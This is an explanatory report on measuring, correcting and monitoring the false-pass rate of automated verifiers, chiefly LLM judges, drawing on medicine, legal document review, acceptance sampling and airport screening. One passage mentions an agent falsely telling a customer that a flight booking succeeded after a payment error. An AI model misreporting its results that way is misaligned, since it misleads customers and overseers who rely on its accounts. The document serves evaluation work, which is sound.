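Venkat and Anjali tested the same checks on planted and real errors. Their system withholds an answer if the answer's confidence score is too low. It withheld every planted error of four kinds, such as a query that names a nonexistent table, and 70–90% of four other kinds. But it withheld only 43.7% of the 410 wrong answers that the model had given. If withholding counts as a fail, *f* was 56% for real errors and between 0% and 30% for planted ones.

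The likely reason is that the planted errors came from the list of faults the checks were meant to catch, while the real errors also included sensible queries that answered a different question. Even the results on planted errors look better than they should, because the system had withheld 33–42% of the same answers before anyone planted an error. Venkat and Anjali conclude that testers should report planted and real errors side by side.

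Planted errors are still useful for defects that rarely appear in a natural sample. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, had almost no examples of a correct answer reached through a wrong concept, so it planted 60 errors that misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. Four LLM judges marked at most about a third of these as errors, so *f* was about two-thirds or higher for these errors.

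### Flawed solutions from experts

Experts can write deliberately flawed work or mark the errors in a model's work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains collections of both kinds in medicine, science, law and other fields. For one collection, experts wrote flawed solutions to difficult science questions. For the law collection, they marked each sentence of 40 model-written answers about contracts and evidence.

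The experts recorded where each error was, so Recchia and colleagues could test whether a judge had found the real flaw. A judge that rejects a flawed contract analysis because of an imaginary spelling mistake gives the right verdict, but it would probably have passed the analysis if it hadn't imagined the mistake. Counting only verdicts would make this judge's *f* look too low.

Expert work is expensive, so the collections are small. Even if all 40 legal answers were defective and a verifier rejected every one, the upper limit for *f* would be about 7%. Experts may also write mistakes that differ from the ones models make. Difficult work is also hard to label, and the experts marked only 222 of 319 medical items as reliable enough to use.

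### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these methods depend on the reference labels, and a few wrong labels can distort *f* badly. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 criteria are unmet. The reference labels mark all 1,000 as unmet, but they also mark 3% of the 9,000 met criteria, or 270, as unmet. A perfect verifier passes those 270, so its measured false-pass rate is 270 out of 1,270, or 21%.

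The distortion grows as defects become rarer, even though the reference is no less accurate.

| Truly unmet, out of 10,000 | Met criteria that the reference fails | Apparent *f* of a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 180 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 270 | 21% |
| 200 | 294 | 60% |

In principle, *f* doesn't depend on how common defects are, but its measured value does when the reference is faulty. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows the same effect for many accuracy measures, including Youden's *J*. It also cites studies in which experts disagreed on 25% of medical cases and about 30% of satellite images, so a 3% error rate is optimistic for difficult work. The distortion is much smaller when about half the items in the test set are defective.

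Errors in the reference can also hide false passes, as Opus's errors may have done in the Harvey and LangChain study. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a faulty reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether both tend to be wrong about the same patients.

Planted errors also give wrong labels if the original work was already flawed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had failed even though they did not contain the planted error. None was a clear false alarm. The judge had found a different, real error in 22 of them, two had wrong labels, and one was unclear.

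Labels from a model can change when someone rebuilds the labeller. Venkat and Anjali lost the program they had used to label answers and wrote a new one. The first program had marked 410 answers wrong. The new one marked 114 of those right, more than a quarter of the supposed defects, and marked 18 answers wrong that the first had marked right.

### Double labelling and adjudication

The standard protection against labelling errors is to have two people label each item independently and a third settle their disagreements, a step called adjudication. If labelling every item twice costs too much, double labelling a random subset still shows how reliable the labels are.

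*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compared human labels with those of a judge that decides whether a model has given in to a user's pressure. On 30 items that two people labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.395 between the people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. The people agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the judge. When that happens, more labels of the same kind won't reveal the judge's true error rate until the labelling standard is clearer.

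The labellers should not see the verifier's verdict. In *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked all 5,068 verdicts of an LLM judge and also found 19 errors in the reference answers. On one of the two benchmarks, they overturned 294 verdicts, 293 of them false fails and one a false pass. But the experts could see each verdict as they checked it, so they may have been slower to question a pass than a fail.

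Rechecking only the items on which the verifier and the reference disagree saves money but misses any defect that both passed. Medical statisticians call this discrepant resolution, and the US medical device regulator, the FDA, singles it out for its problems in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 criteria are unmet and the verifier passes 20 of them, so *f* is 20%. The reference passes 15 of the unmet criteria, including 10 that the verifier also passes. Against this reference, the verifier appears to pass 10 of 85 unmet criteria, or 12%. A perfect recheck of every disagreement finds the five unmet criteria that only the reference had passed, so the estimate falls to 10 of 90, or 11%, which is further from the true 20%.

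The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, as *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* recommends. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a similar design. Reviewers who could not see the original labels rechecked every item that at least one of two judges appeared to get wrong, and a sample of those that both appeared to get right.

This sample may need to be large. In the example, suppose the verifier also passes 855 of the 900 met criteria and the reference passes all of them. The 10 hidden false passes are then among 865 agreed passes, so a sample of 100 would contain about one.

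### Adjusting for a faulty reference

If the reference's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. In the example with 10,000 criteria, suppose an imperfect verifier passes 400 of the 1,270 that the reference failed, an apparent *f* of 31%. If the verifier's false-fail rate is 5%, it should pass about 257 of the 270 criteria that the reference wrongly failed. That leaves about 143 false passes among the 1,000 criteria that were actually unmet, so *f* is about 14%.

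This adjustment assumes that the verifier and the reference make their mistakes independently. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* states the same condition for three standard methods in medicine, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to human labels for LLM judges. The assumption is often doubtful, because an ambiguous criterion can mislead both a person and a model.

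Without that assumption, the data give only a range. The verifier might have passed all 270 of the wrongly failed criteria or none of them, so between 130 and 400 of its passes were actually false, and *f* is between 13% and 40%. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) derives such ranges for medical tests and shows that they are common when the reference is imperfect.

If nobody knows how accurate the reference is, evaluators should report agreement with it rather than error rates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" for laboratory tests in this situation.

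### Correcting a pass rate

Once *f* and *g* are known, they can correct the verifier's pass rate. As in the study of student feedback, if a share *s* of the work is sound, the share that passes is

observed pass rate = *s*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *s*)*f* = *f* + *s*(1 − *f* − *g*).

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (observed pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*).

In the 1,000-item example, *f* is 20%, *g* is 5% and 87.5% of the work passes, so the corrected share is (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.90. For the batch with 400 defective items, it is (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.60. Both results are correct.

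The same *f* and *g* work for both batches even though defects are four times as common in the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that some other corrections fail when the defect rate changes. One popular method measures the gap between the pass rate and the true share of correct work on a labelled batch, then adds that gap to later pass rates. The gap in the first batch is 2.5 points. Adding it to the second batch's 65% pass rate gives 67.5%, but the true share is 60%.

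The correction requires *f* and *g* to be the same in the new work. If a tester measured *f* on easy planted defects and got 5% instead of the true 20%, the estimate for the second batch would be 67% instead of 60%. The estimate for the first batch would be off by less than 2 points, because that batch contains few defects.

### How uncertainty carries over

The corrected share is uncertain because the observed pass rate, *f* and *g* are all estimates. If *n* items have only the verifier's verdict, and *f* and *g* come from *m*<sub>0</sub> defective and *m*<sub>1</sub> sound labelled items, the variance of *s* is approximately

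[*P*(1 − *P*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*²*g*(1 − *g*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (1 − *f* − *g*)²,

where *P* is the observed pass rate. A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations, the square root of the variance, on either side of the estimate.

With 100 labelled items of each kind, the estimate for the first batch is 90% plus or minus 5.9 points. Running the verifier on unlimited further work would narrow the margin only to 5.2 points, because it would not improve the estimates of *f* and *g*. Dividing by (1 − *f* − *g*)² also makes a poor verifier's results very uncertain. If *J* were 0.25 instead of 0.75, the same numerator would give an interval three times as wide.

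About three-quarters of the top line comes from uncertainty in *g*, because most of the work is sound. A labelled set used to estimate the quality of a batch should therefore contain more sound items. The allocation rule in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would use about 44 defective and 156 sound items, which narrows the interval from 5.9 to 5.2 points. But 44 defective items would measure *f* only to within about 12 points, so the same set would be poor for deciding whether the verifier passes too much defective work.

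Labelling 200 random items from the batch and ignoring the verifier would give an interval of 4.2 points, which is narrower than any of these. The same paper found that none of seven LLM judges was accurate enough to improve on direct human labelling in comparisons of chatbot answers, though one judge was on an easier benchmark. If *f* and *g* are equal, the correction has an advantage only when both are below about 15%, even with unlimited unlabelled work. The correction is more attractive when the labels already exist and can be reused for many later batches.

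### Error rates known only within bounds

With few labels, the estimates of *f* and *g* can be far from the true values, and the corrected defect share may even fall below 0% or above 100%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by estimating *f*, *g* and the defect share together. It finds the values that best fit both the labelled and the unlabelled work, while keeping *f* and *g* within ranges calculated from the labelled items.

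In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other recent methods, roughly the improvement expected from 10% more labels. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

The allowed ranges can bias the estimate. If they exclude the true rates, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how much work the verifier checks. Shen and colleagues show that when defects are rare, an error in *g* affects the estimate more than an equal error in *f*. If a tenth of the work is defective, a one-point error in *g* shifts the estimate about nine times as much as the same error in *f*.

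A simpler approach is to calculate the corrected share at the ends of the plausible ranges for *f* and *g*, which gives limits instead of a single estimate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) develops the general theory. If *f* is between 15% and 25%, *g* is between 3% and 7%, and 87.5% of the work passes, then between 87% and 93% of all the work is sound.

This can also allow for planted defects being easier to catch than real ones. If *f* might be as high as 40% on real defects, the range for the first batch widens to 83–93%, and the range for the second, where 65% passes, is 44–64%.

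## How can the rate be monitored when work that passed is not checked again?

Once a verifier is in use, people usually check only the work it fails. In the 1,000-item example, with *f* = 20%, *g* = 5% and 100 defective items, they would read 125 items and find 80 real defects and 45 false fails. They could calculate that 64% of the fails were justified, but they could not calculate *f* because they would see none of the 20 defects that passed. Their records would look the same if the verifier had missed 200 defects instead of 20.

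Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines who gets a more reliable check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of those with a normal scan do.

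| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

A normal scan in someone with cancer is a false pass. Among the people who had a biopsy, 5 of the 55 with cancer had a normal scan, so *f* appears to be 9%.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, which scales each row up to everyone with that scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. The correction therefore raises *f* to 50 out of 117, or 43%, and lowers the false-fail rate *g* from 42% to 9%.

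The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. This assumption would be wrong if doctors ordered biopsies after a normal scan only for patients with worrying symptoms. An organisation that checks its own verifier can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which passes to recheck.

A harder problem is that the corrected *f* is unstable when there are few missed cases. If the biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected *f* would have been 13% instead of 23%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported no missed cases, so its corrected *f* was 0%. One missed case would have raised it to 30%. In a heart study with 32 missed cases, changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved *f* by only about 3 percentage points.

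Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it.

### Auditing a sample of the passes

The remedy is to recheck some of the work that passed:

1. List everything the verifier passed during the period and draw a random sample.
2. Mix in some of the fails and hide the verdicts, so that reviewers don't know what the verifier decided.
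3. Have a second person confirm each defect that the reviewers find.
4. Multiply the share of defective items in the sample by the total number of passes. This gives *M*, the estimated number of missed defects.
5. Count the real defects among the fails, *C*, and calculate *f* = *M* / (*M* + *C*).

In the example, a random sample of 300 of the 875 passes should contain about seven defects. If it contains exactly seven, the estimated number of missed defects is 7/300 × 875, or about 20. The verifier caught 80, so *f* is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%.

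The 95% interval runs from 11 to 37 missed defects, which puts *f* between 12% and 32%. This range applies only to this batch. The verifier's long-run rate is less certain, because chance also affects how many defects it misses in any batch. If the sample contains no defects, the batch probably has no more than seven, and *f* is at most about 8%.

Auditors' mistakes also bias the estimate. Suppose they recognise 90% of the defects that the verifier caught but only half of those it missed, which are probably subtler. They would count 72 caught and 10 missed, and estimate *f* at 12%. False alarms have the opposite effect. If auditors wrongly reject 1% of the sound passes, they add about nine defects that don't exist to the missed count, and the estimate rises to 26%, so a second person should confirm any defects they report.

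### Checking risky work more often

Auditors can find more defects with the same effort if they check risky work more often. Suppose that 175 of the 875 passes are risky, perhaps because they are unusually long or the judge was unsure, and that these contain 14 of the 20 missed defects. A simple random sample of 300 passes would include about 60 risky ones. Auditors could instead check 150 risky passes and 150 others.

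They might then find 12 defects among the risky items and one among the others. They must scale up each group's count separately, which gives estimates of 12/150 × 175 = 14 and 1/150 × 700 = 5, or 19 in all. If they ignored the groups, they would estimate the share of defective passes at 13/300, or 4.3%, when the true share is 2.3%.

This sample would be about as precise as a plain sample of 390 and would find nearly twice as many defects as a plain sample of 300. But each defect found in the low-risk group represents almost five, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate considerably. If auditors skip that group entirely, they again know nothing about most of the passes. Shen and colleagues group work by the judge's confidence and can likewise assign more of the human labels to the groups where the labels are less predictable.

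### How large a sample shows that the rate has doubled

An audit can also show whether the verifier is getting worse. Suppose 2.3% of passes have long been defective, so a monthly sample of 300 contains seven defects on average. If the organisation investigates whenever a sample contains 12 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the defect share doubles, a sample will contain 12 or more about 72% of the time. Raising the chance of detecting the doubling to 80% takes a sample of about 400.

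These figures treat the old rate as known. If it also comes from a sample, each of the two samples needs about 780 items. The total number of passes hardly matters, so an organisation with 100,000 passes a month needs about the same sample as one with 1,000.

The defect share among passes can double because the verifier misses a larger share of defects or because the work contains more of them. The number of defects caught helps to distinguish between these causes. Suppose the work has 100 defects and *f* is 20%, so the verifier catches 80. If *f* rises to 40% and the work stays the same, the verifier catches 60. If the number of defects rises to 200 and *f* stays the same, the verifier catches 160.

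The pass rate alone can be misleading. When *f* rises to 40%, the share of work that passes rises from 87.5% to 89.5%, which could look like an improvement in the work.

### Documents that a search sets aside

Lawyers in the United States have used audits of this kind for years. In a lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents, and a company may have millions to search. Lawyers use software or search terms to choose which documents to read, and they set the rest aside. If setting a document aside counts as a pass, a relevant document that was set aside is a false pass.

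Lawyers use an elusion test to check the documents that a search set aside as not relevant. They read a random sample of these documents to estimate the elusion rate, the share that are in fact relevant, which is the defect share among passes. They are usually more interested in recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, which is 1 − *f*.

People often confuse the elusion rate with *f*. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. The software sets aside 900,000 as irrelevant, and 5% of these are in fact relevant. The elusion rate is therefore 5%, but the software missed 45,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents, so *f* is 45%.

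In a second example, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and lawyers find 10 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 from the pile. The elusion rate is 0.67% and *f* is about 33%, but the 95% interval for *f* runs from 17% to 59%. Even this range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the figure of 10,000 were exact, when it was estimated from an earlier sample.

Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. They recommend that reviewers first read the sample without knowing how the software classified each document, then look again at the documents on which they and the software disagreed, and log every change.

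Sampling only the unread documents can also make a search look better than it was. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that people have read, because they may have marked relevant documents as irrelevant. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers found about 55% of the relevant documents, compared with 96% for a generative AI system.

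Deal Genius ran an elusion test in the patent case *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*. Favro, the court-appointed official who settled the parties' dispute, describes the test in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023). After repeating its email searches and producing 54 documents, Deal Genius read a sample of 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents it had set aside and found two relevant ones.

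That is an elusion rate of 0.08%. By then the pile had grown to about 660,000 documents, so Favro estimated that it held about 530 relevant ones. The sample contained only two relevant documents, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 70 to 2,000. Even the low end is more than the repeated search had produced.

O2COOL then asked for one more search, which combined the words "neck" and "fan" with two people's names. It found 28 documents, all of them relevant. None of the 28 had been in the sample. Favro saw this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

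The order was sensible, but this reason for it was weak. The sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so even if Deal Genius drew it perfectly, it had about an 89% chance of containing none of those 28 documents. The real problem was the sample's size. According to Favro, lawyers usually choose a size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points, which is almost 12,000 documents in a pile of 590,000.

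### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they buy parts in bulk. They can't test every part, so they test a sample and decide from the result whether to accept the whole batch. This is called acceptance sampling. A sampling plan sets the sample size and the largest number of defects the buyer will tolerate in the sample.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of testing 134 parts from a batch of 1,000 and accepting the batch if no more than three of the tested parts are defective. The batch has a 97% chance of acceptance if 1% of its parts are defective, and an 8% chance if 5% are.

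*What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the two risks in such a plan. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a batch of acceptable quality, here 3%. The consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a batch of unacceptable quality, here 8%. These risks are the false-fail and false-pass rates for whole batches.

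The same plan could apply to work that a verifier has passed. Suppose an organisation audits 134 of the 875 passes before releasing any of them, and holds the batch if it finds four or more defects. If the 875 contained 20 defects, it would release the batch about 63% of the time. If that is too often, it can hold the batch at fewer defects or audit a larger sample.

An organisation that rejects a batch can recheck all of it and correct every defect. This limits the average defective share after inspection, however bad the incoming work is. In one plan in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the buyer tests 50 parts from each batch of 2,000 and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. The average defective share after inspection peaks at about 2.7%, when about 4.5% of the incoming parts are defective. If the parts are worse than that, the average falls because the buyer rejects more batches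 and corrects every defect in them.

A two-stage plan has about the same risks as the plan with 134 parts but needs fewer tests on average. The buyer first tests 88 parts, accepts the batch if at most one is defective and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the buyer tests another 88.

These figures are calculated from probability theory, not measured in factories, and they assume that the inspector recognises every defective part. That assumption is more realistic for a cracked bolt than for a misleading paragraph in a memo.

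### False threats in airport baggage

Airports test security screeners by planting fake threats in real work. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine shows that the threat was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If the screener misses the threat, the machine records the miss, which is a false pass.

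Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

Screeners who caught more of the planted images also caught more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher on the planted images went with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But the planted images were easier, and screeners missed a larger share of the real items (21%) than of the planted images. The planted images were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but the miss rate on them understated *f*.

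One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport. They judged 34% to have visible faults or show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% when the threat was in a bag and 65% when it was among loose items in a tray.

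Screeners' scores on the planted images rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, because the airport was required to replace only a small share each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. As the scores rose, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. For 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, each screener had to be tested on 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

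### Planting defects in live work

An organisation can do the same with an automated verifier. It takes work that people have checked, adds a known defect, and sends it through the verifier along with the real work. Each planted item needs a hidden label so that another program can remove it before its defect is released. The organisation must also exclude planted items from its normal pass rate and any training data.

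Planted defects show a change in *f* much sooner than an audit does. If *f* rises from 20% to 40%, detecting the change with 80% probability takes about 35 planted defects or about 400 audited passes. Most audited passes are sound, so an audit finds few defects, while every planted item tests whether the verifier catches a defect.

But planted defects are often easier to catch than natural ones, as tests before use also show, so they work best as an early warning, while the audit provides the estimate of *f*. The planted set also needs to be replaced regularly. If engineers adjust the judge's prompt until it catches every planted defect, its score will improve even if it misses as many natural defects as before.

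The auditors need testing too. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to notice things that rarely occur. Defects are rare in the example, at about one in 44 passes. Planting a few defects in the audit sample would help keep the auditors alert and show how many defects they miss.

### Complaints and control charts

Some missed defects are discovered later, when a client complains, a colleague corrects an error or a court orders a lawyer to explain a citation. These reports can't be used alone to estimate *f*, because most missed defects may never be discovered. If audits suggest that 20 defects pass each month and clients report two, the organisation hears about only a tenth of them.

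The reports are still useful if someone traces each one to the month the work passed. A defect reported in June may have passed in March, under an older version of the judge. If the auditors had also approved that item, the audit was wrong too.

A control chart helps separate real changes from chance. It shows each month's audit result next to the long-run average and a limit that the result should rarely exceed. The limit is usually three standard deviations above the average, so if the average is seven defects in a sample of 300, a month with 15 or more exceeds it.

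That limit produces a false alarm about once in 200 months, but it would catch a doubling in any one month only about 40% of the time. A limit of 12 catches more real changes but causes more false alarms, so the choice depends on which error would do more harm. Combining two months of results, with a limit of 21 defects in 600 audited passes, would catch a doubling about 90% of the time, but only after two months.

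### When the judge or the work changes

A new version of the judge model or its prompt can change *f*, so it needs testing before use. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges from two model families on four sets of work. Of 18 comparisons between one version and the next larger or newer one, only two showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy, both when the smallest Qwen3 model was replaced with the next size up.

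The lack of a significant gain doesn't mean that the judges behaved identically, because overall accuracy can hide a change in *f*.

The most efficient test is to run the old and new judges on the same work and have people check every item on which they disagree. Suppose the new judge passes 30 items that the old one failed, and 12 of these are defective. It also fails 25 items that the old one passed, and four of these are defective. The new judge has eight more false passes than the old one. Defects that both judges pass don't affect this difference, but they do affect *f*, so the organisation still needs an audit.

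Software around the model can also change the results. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated their verdicts. When the program could not read a judge's first answer, it recorded a preference for option A. It did not log how often this happened, so the researchers could not tell how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate. An organisation should therefore record the model version, the prompt, the judge's full reply and any verdict the software filled in by default.

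A change in the mix of work can raise *f* even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge misses 10% of the defects in leases and 40% of those in merger memos. If a third of all defects are in merger memos, *f* is 20%, and if that share rises to two-thirds, *f* rises to 30%. The pass-rate correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would then need a new estimate of *f*. Separate estimates for leases and merger memos would show what had changed.

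The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, similarly recommends comparing an LLM judge with human experts, measuring its two error rates and continuing to test it on work from actual use. Few teams seem to have published the false-pass rates they find this way, so the best measurements of this kind of monitoring come from fields such as airport security.

### A monthly plan

Suppose a law firm uses an LLM judge to check 1,000 memos a month. Lawyers read every memo that fails. The firm also audits a random sample of 300 passes and sends 40 memos with planted defects through the judge. It investigates if the audit finds at least 12 defects or if the judge passes at least 13 of the 40 memos. If nothing has changed, one of these thresholds will be reached by chance about once a year.

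The table shows a normal month and two months in which the audit sets off an alarm.

| | Normal month | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos passed | 875 | 893 | 800 |
| Defects caught among the fails | 80 | 62 | 158 |
| Defects in 300 audited passes | 7 | 13 | 14 |
| Planted defects passed, out of 40 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Estimated defects missed | 20 | 39 | 37 |
| Estimated *f* | 20% | 38% | 19% |

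In month A, the judge has probably become more lenient. It caught fewer real defects and passed twice as many planted ones. The firm should check whether the model, the prompt or the mix of memos has changed, and return to the previous version of the judge if an update caused the problem. It should also recheck the 593 unaudited passes, which probably contain about 26 more defects.

In month B, the judge is working as before, but the memos are worse. Replacing the judge would not address the cause, so the firm should find out why the memos contain twice as many defects. Meanwhile, clients are receiving almost twice as many defective memos as usual, so these passes also need rechecking.

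At 20 minutes per memo, the audit takes 100 hours a month. A firm that can't spare that much time could audit 100 passes a month and combine the results every three months. The estimate would be about as precise, but if the judge became more lenient, the firm might not notice for most of a quarter. The planted defects would still provide a monthly check, and the firm could run a larger audit whenever that check raised an alarm or someone changed the judge.

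## What lowers the false-pass rate, and at what price?

The simplest way to lower the false-pass rate is to raise the standard for a pass. For example, a team that asks an LLM judge for 16 separate verdicts on one piece of work can fail it after four rejections instead of 12. The lower threshold catches more defective work but also rejects more sound work.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on solutions to research-level mathematics problems, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. When they allowed at most 5% of the correct solutions to fail, the false-pass rate *f* was 64%. When they allowed 10%, it was 51%. A stricter threshold reduces false passes but fails more correct solutions, and it doesn't make the judge better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

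A team therefore has to decide which error to limit. A firm that sends work straight to clients might set a maximum for the false-pass rate *f* and then keep the false-fail rate *g* as low as it can. Nie and colleagues instead set a maximum for *g* and then catch as many invalid solutions as possible, which they call one-sided verification. Their verifier screens attempts at hard problems before human experts read them. Correct attempts are rare, so a false fail could lose a discovery, while a false pass takes up some of an expert's reading time.

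If a share *s* of the attempts is correct, the number that experts must read for each correct one they receive is

1 + (1 − *s*)*f* / (*s*(1 − *g*)).

With *s* = 5% and *g* = 5%, this is 1 + 20*f*. Experts would read about 13 attempts per correct one if *f* were 62%, and about 7 if *f* were 30%.

### Looking for errors, then checking them

OSVerify, Nie and colleagues' system, lowers *f* without raising the limit on *g*. It splits the judge's work in two, on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. A proposer reads the whole solution, then its halves and quarters, and lists anything that might be wrong. A validator considers each suspected error separately and votes 16 times on whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if any suspected error gets enough "serious" votes.

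The table gives the false-pass rate when the verifier may reject at most 5% of correct solutions. The Putnam100 problems come from a university competition, and the FirstProof-Eval problems are research-level.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 10% | 17% | 38% |

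A rate of 100% means the judge could stay within the limit only by passing everything. For the last row, the researchers trained the validator on 1,687 suspected errors, each labelled as serious or not.

These figures are somewhat too favorable because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on. The sets contain only 35 to 50 correct solutions each, so a 5% limit allows one or two false fails. In a fairer test, they chose the threshold on 100 other correct solutions and applied it to Putnam100. OSVerify passed 13 of 58 invalid solutions (22%) and rejected 2 of 50 correct ones. The vote of 16 could meet the limit only by passing every solution, because at least two of the 100 correct solutions had received 16 rejections.

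OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per solution on Hard2Verify. That is a lot, but using the same number of tokens for more votes would not have worked as well. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, OSVerify caught 86% of the invalid solutions and voting caught 41%. Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, estimates that checking a whole paper takes one to five hours.

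Liu also describes a draft number theory proof in which OSVerify found an error after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found none. The developers chose this example, so it shows that the method can find errors that ordinary reviews miss, but not how often it does.

### More explicit rubrics

A more explicit rubric leaves a judge less room to credit work that is related to the requirement but doesn't meet it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which judges agents that carry out tasks on websites. The paper informally estimates that better rubrics produced about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people.

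They found that when a model writes and applies a rubric in one step, it tends to fit the criteria to whatever the agent did, so they had it write the rubric from the task alone. They also removed overlapping criteria and requirements the model had invented. Removing these mainly prevents false fails, since overlapping criteria penalise one mistake several times.

Another approach is to derive the rubric from work whose outcome is known. In RubricForge, Quinn and colleagues' method, a judge scores labelled runs by an agent. A model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. RubricForge keeps the version that does best on a separate set of runs. Producing the rubric took 111 labelled runs and 208 calls to the judge, after which each new run needs only one call.

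Of 62 new customer-service runs, 52 had failed. The judge passed 9 of those 52 with a general rubric and 6 with the new one. The false-pass rate therefore fell by a third, from 17.3% to 11.5%, although Quinn and colleagues describe the drop as roughly half. In one of the three runs whose verdict changed, the agent told the customer that a flight booking had succeeded when it had returned a payment error.

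Three cases are weak evidence, because if the two rubrics were equally good, three differing verdicts would all favour the same one a quarter of the time by chance. On a set of shopping tasks, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The customer-service judge was also poor with either rubric, since it rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs. Of the eight runs it passed with the new rubric, six had failed.

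Asking a judge to work through a checklist had a similarly small effect on DeepSeek's false passes in the legal study. Explicit rubrics are worth having because they take little effort, but these results do not support relying on them alone.

### Programs for facts that a program can check

A program can check some requirements more reliably than a judge can, such as whether a total matches the rows above it. Scale AI starts with a rubric written by professionals, uses a program to check every item that can be checked exactly, and leaves the rest to a judge. The program gives the same verdict each time, whereas Shi and colleagues' judge scored three identical copies of one document 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

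They require every new check to catch a defective example before it goes into use. They also recommend hard gates, which fail a document if a central fact is wrong, however good the rest is. In their planted-error test, all 38 grading programs passed documents in which the key number was wrong. A gate on that number would have corrected the 13 programs that detected the error, but the other 25 needed a new check.

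Efforts to lower the false-pass rate cause more false fails when a check is too narrow. Shi and colleagues criticise a public benchmark in which an agent that schedules a meeting correctly can score zero because of a small formatting difference. A new check should therefore also pass several sound documents that do the task in different ways. Shi and colleagues give no false-pass rate for their finished verifiers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

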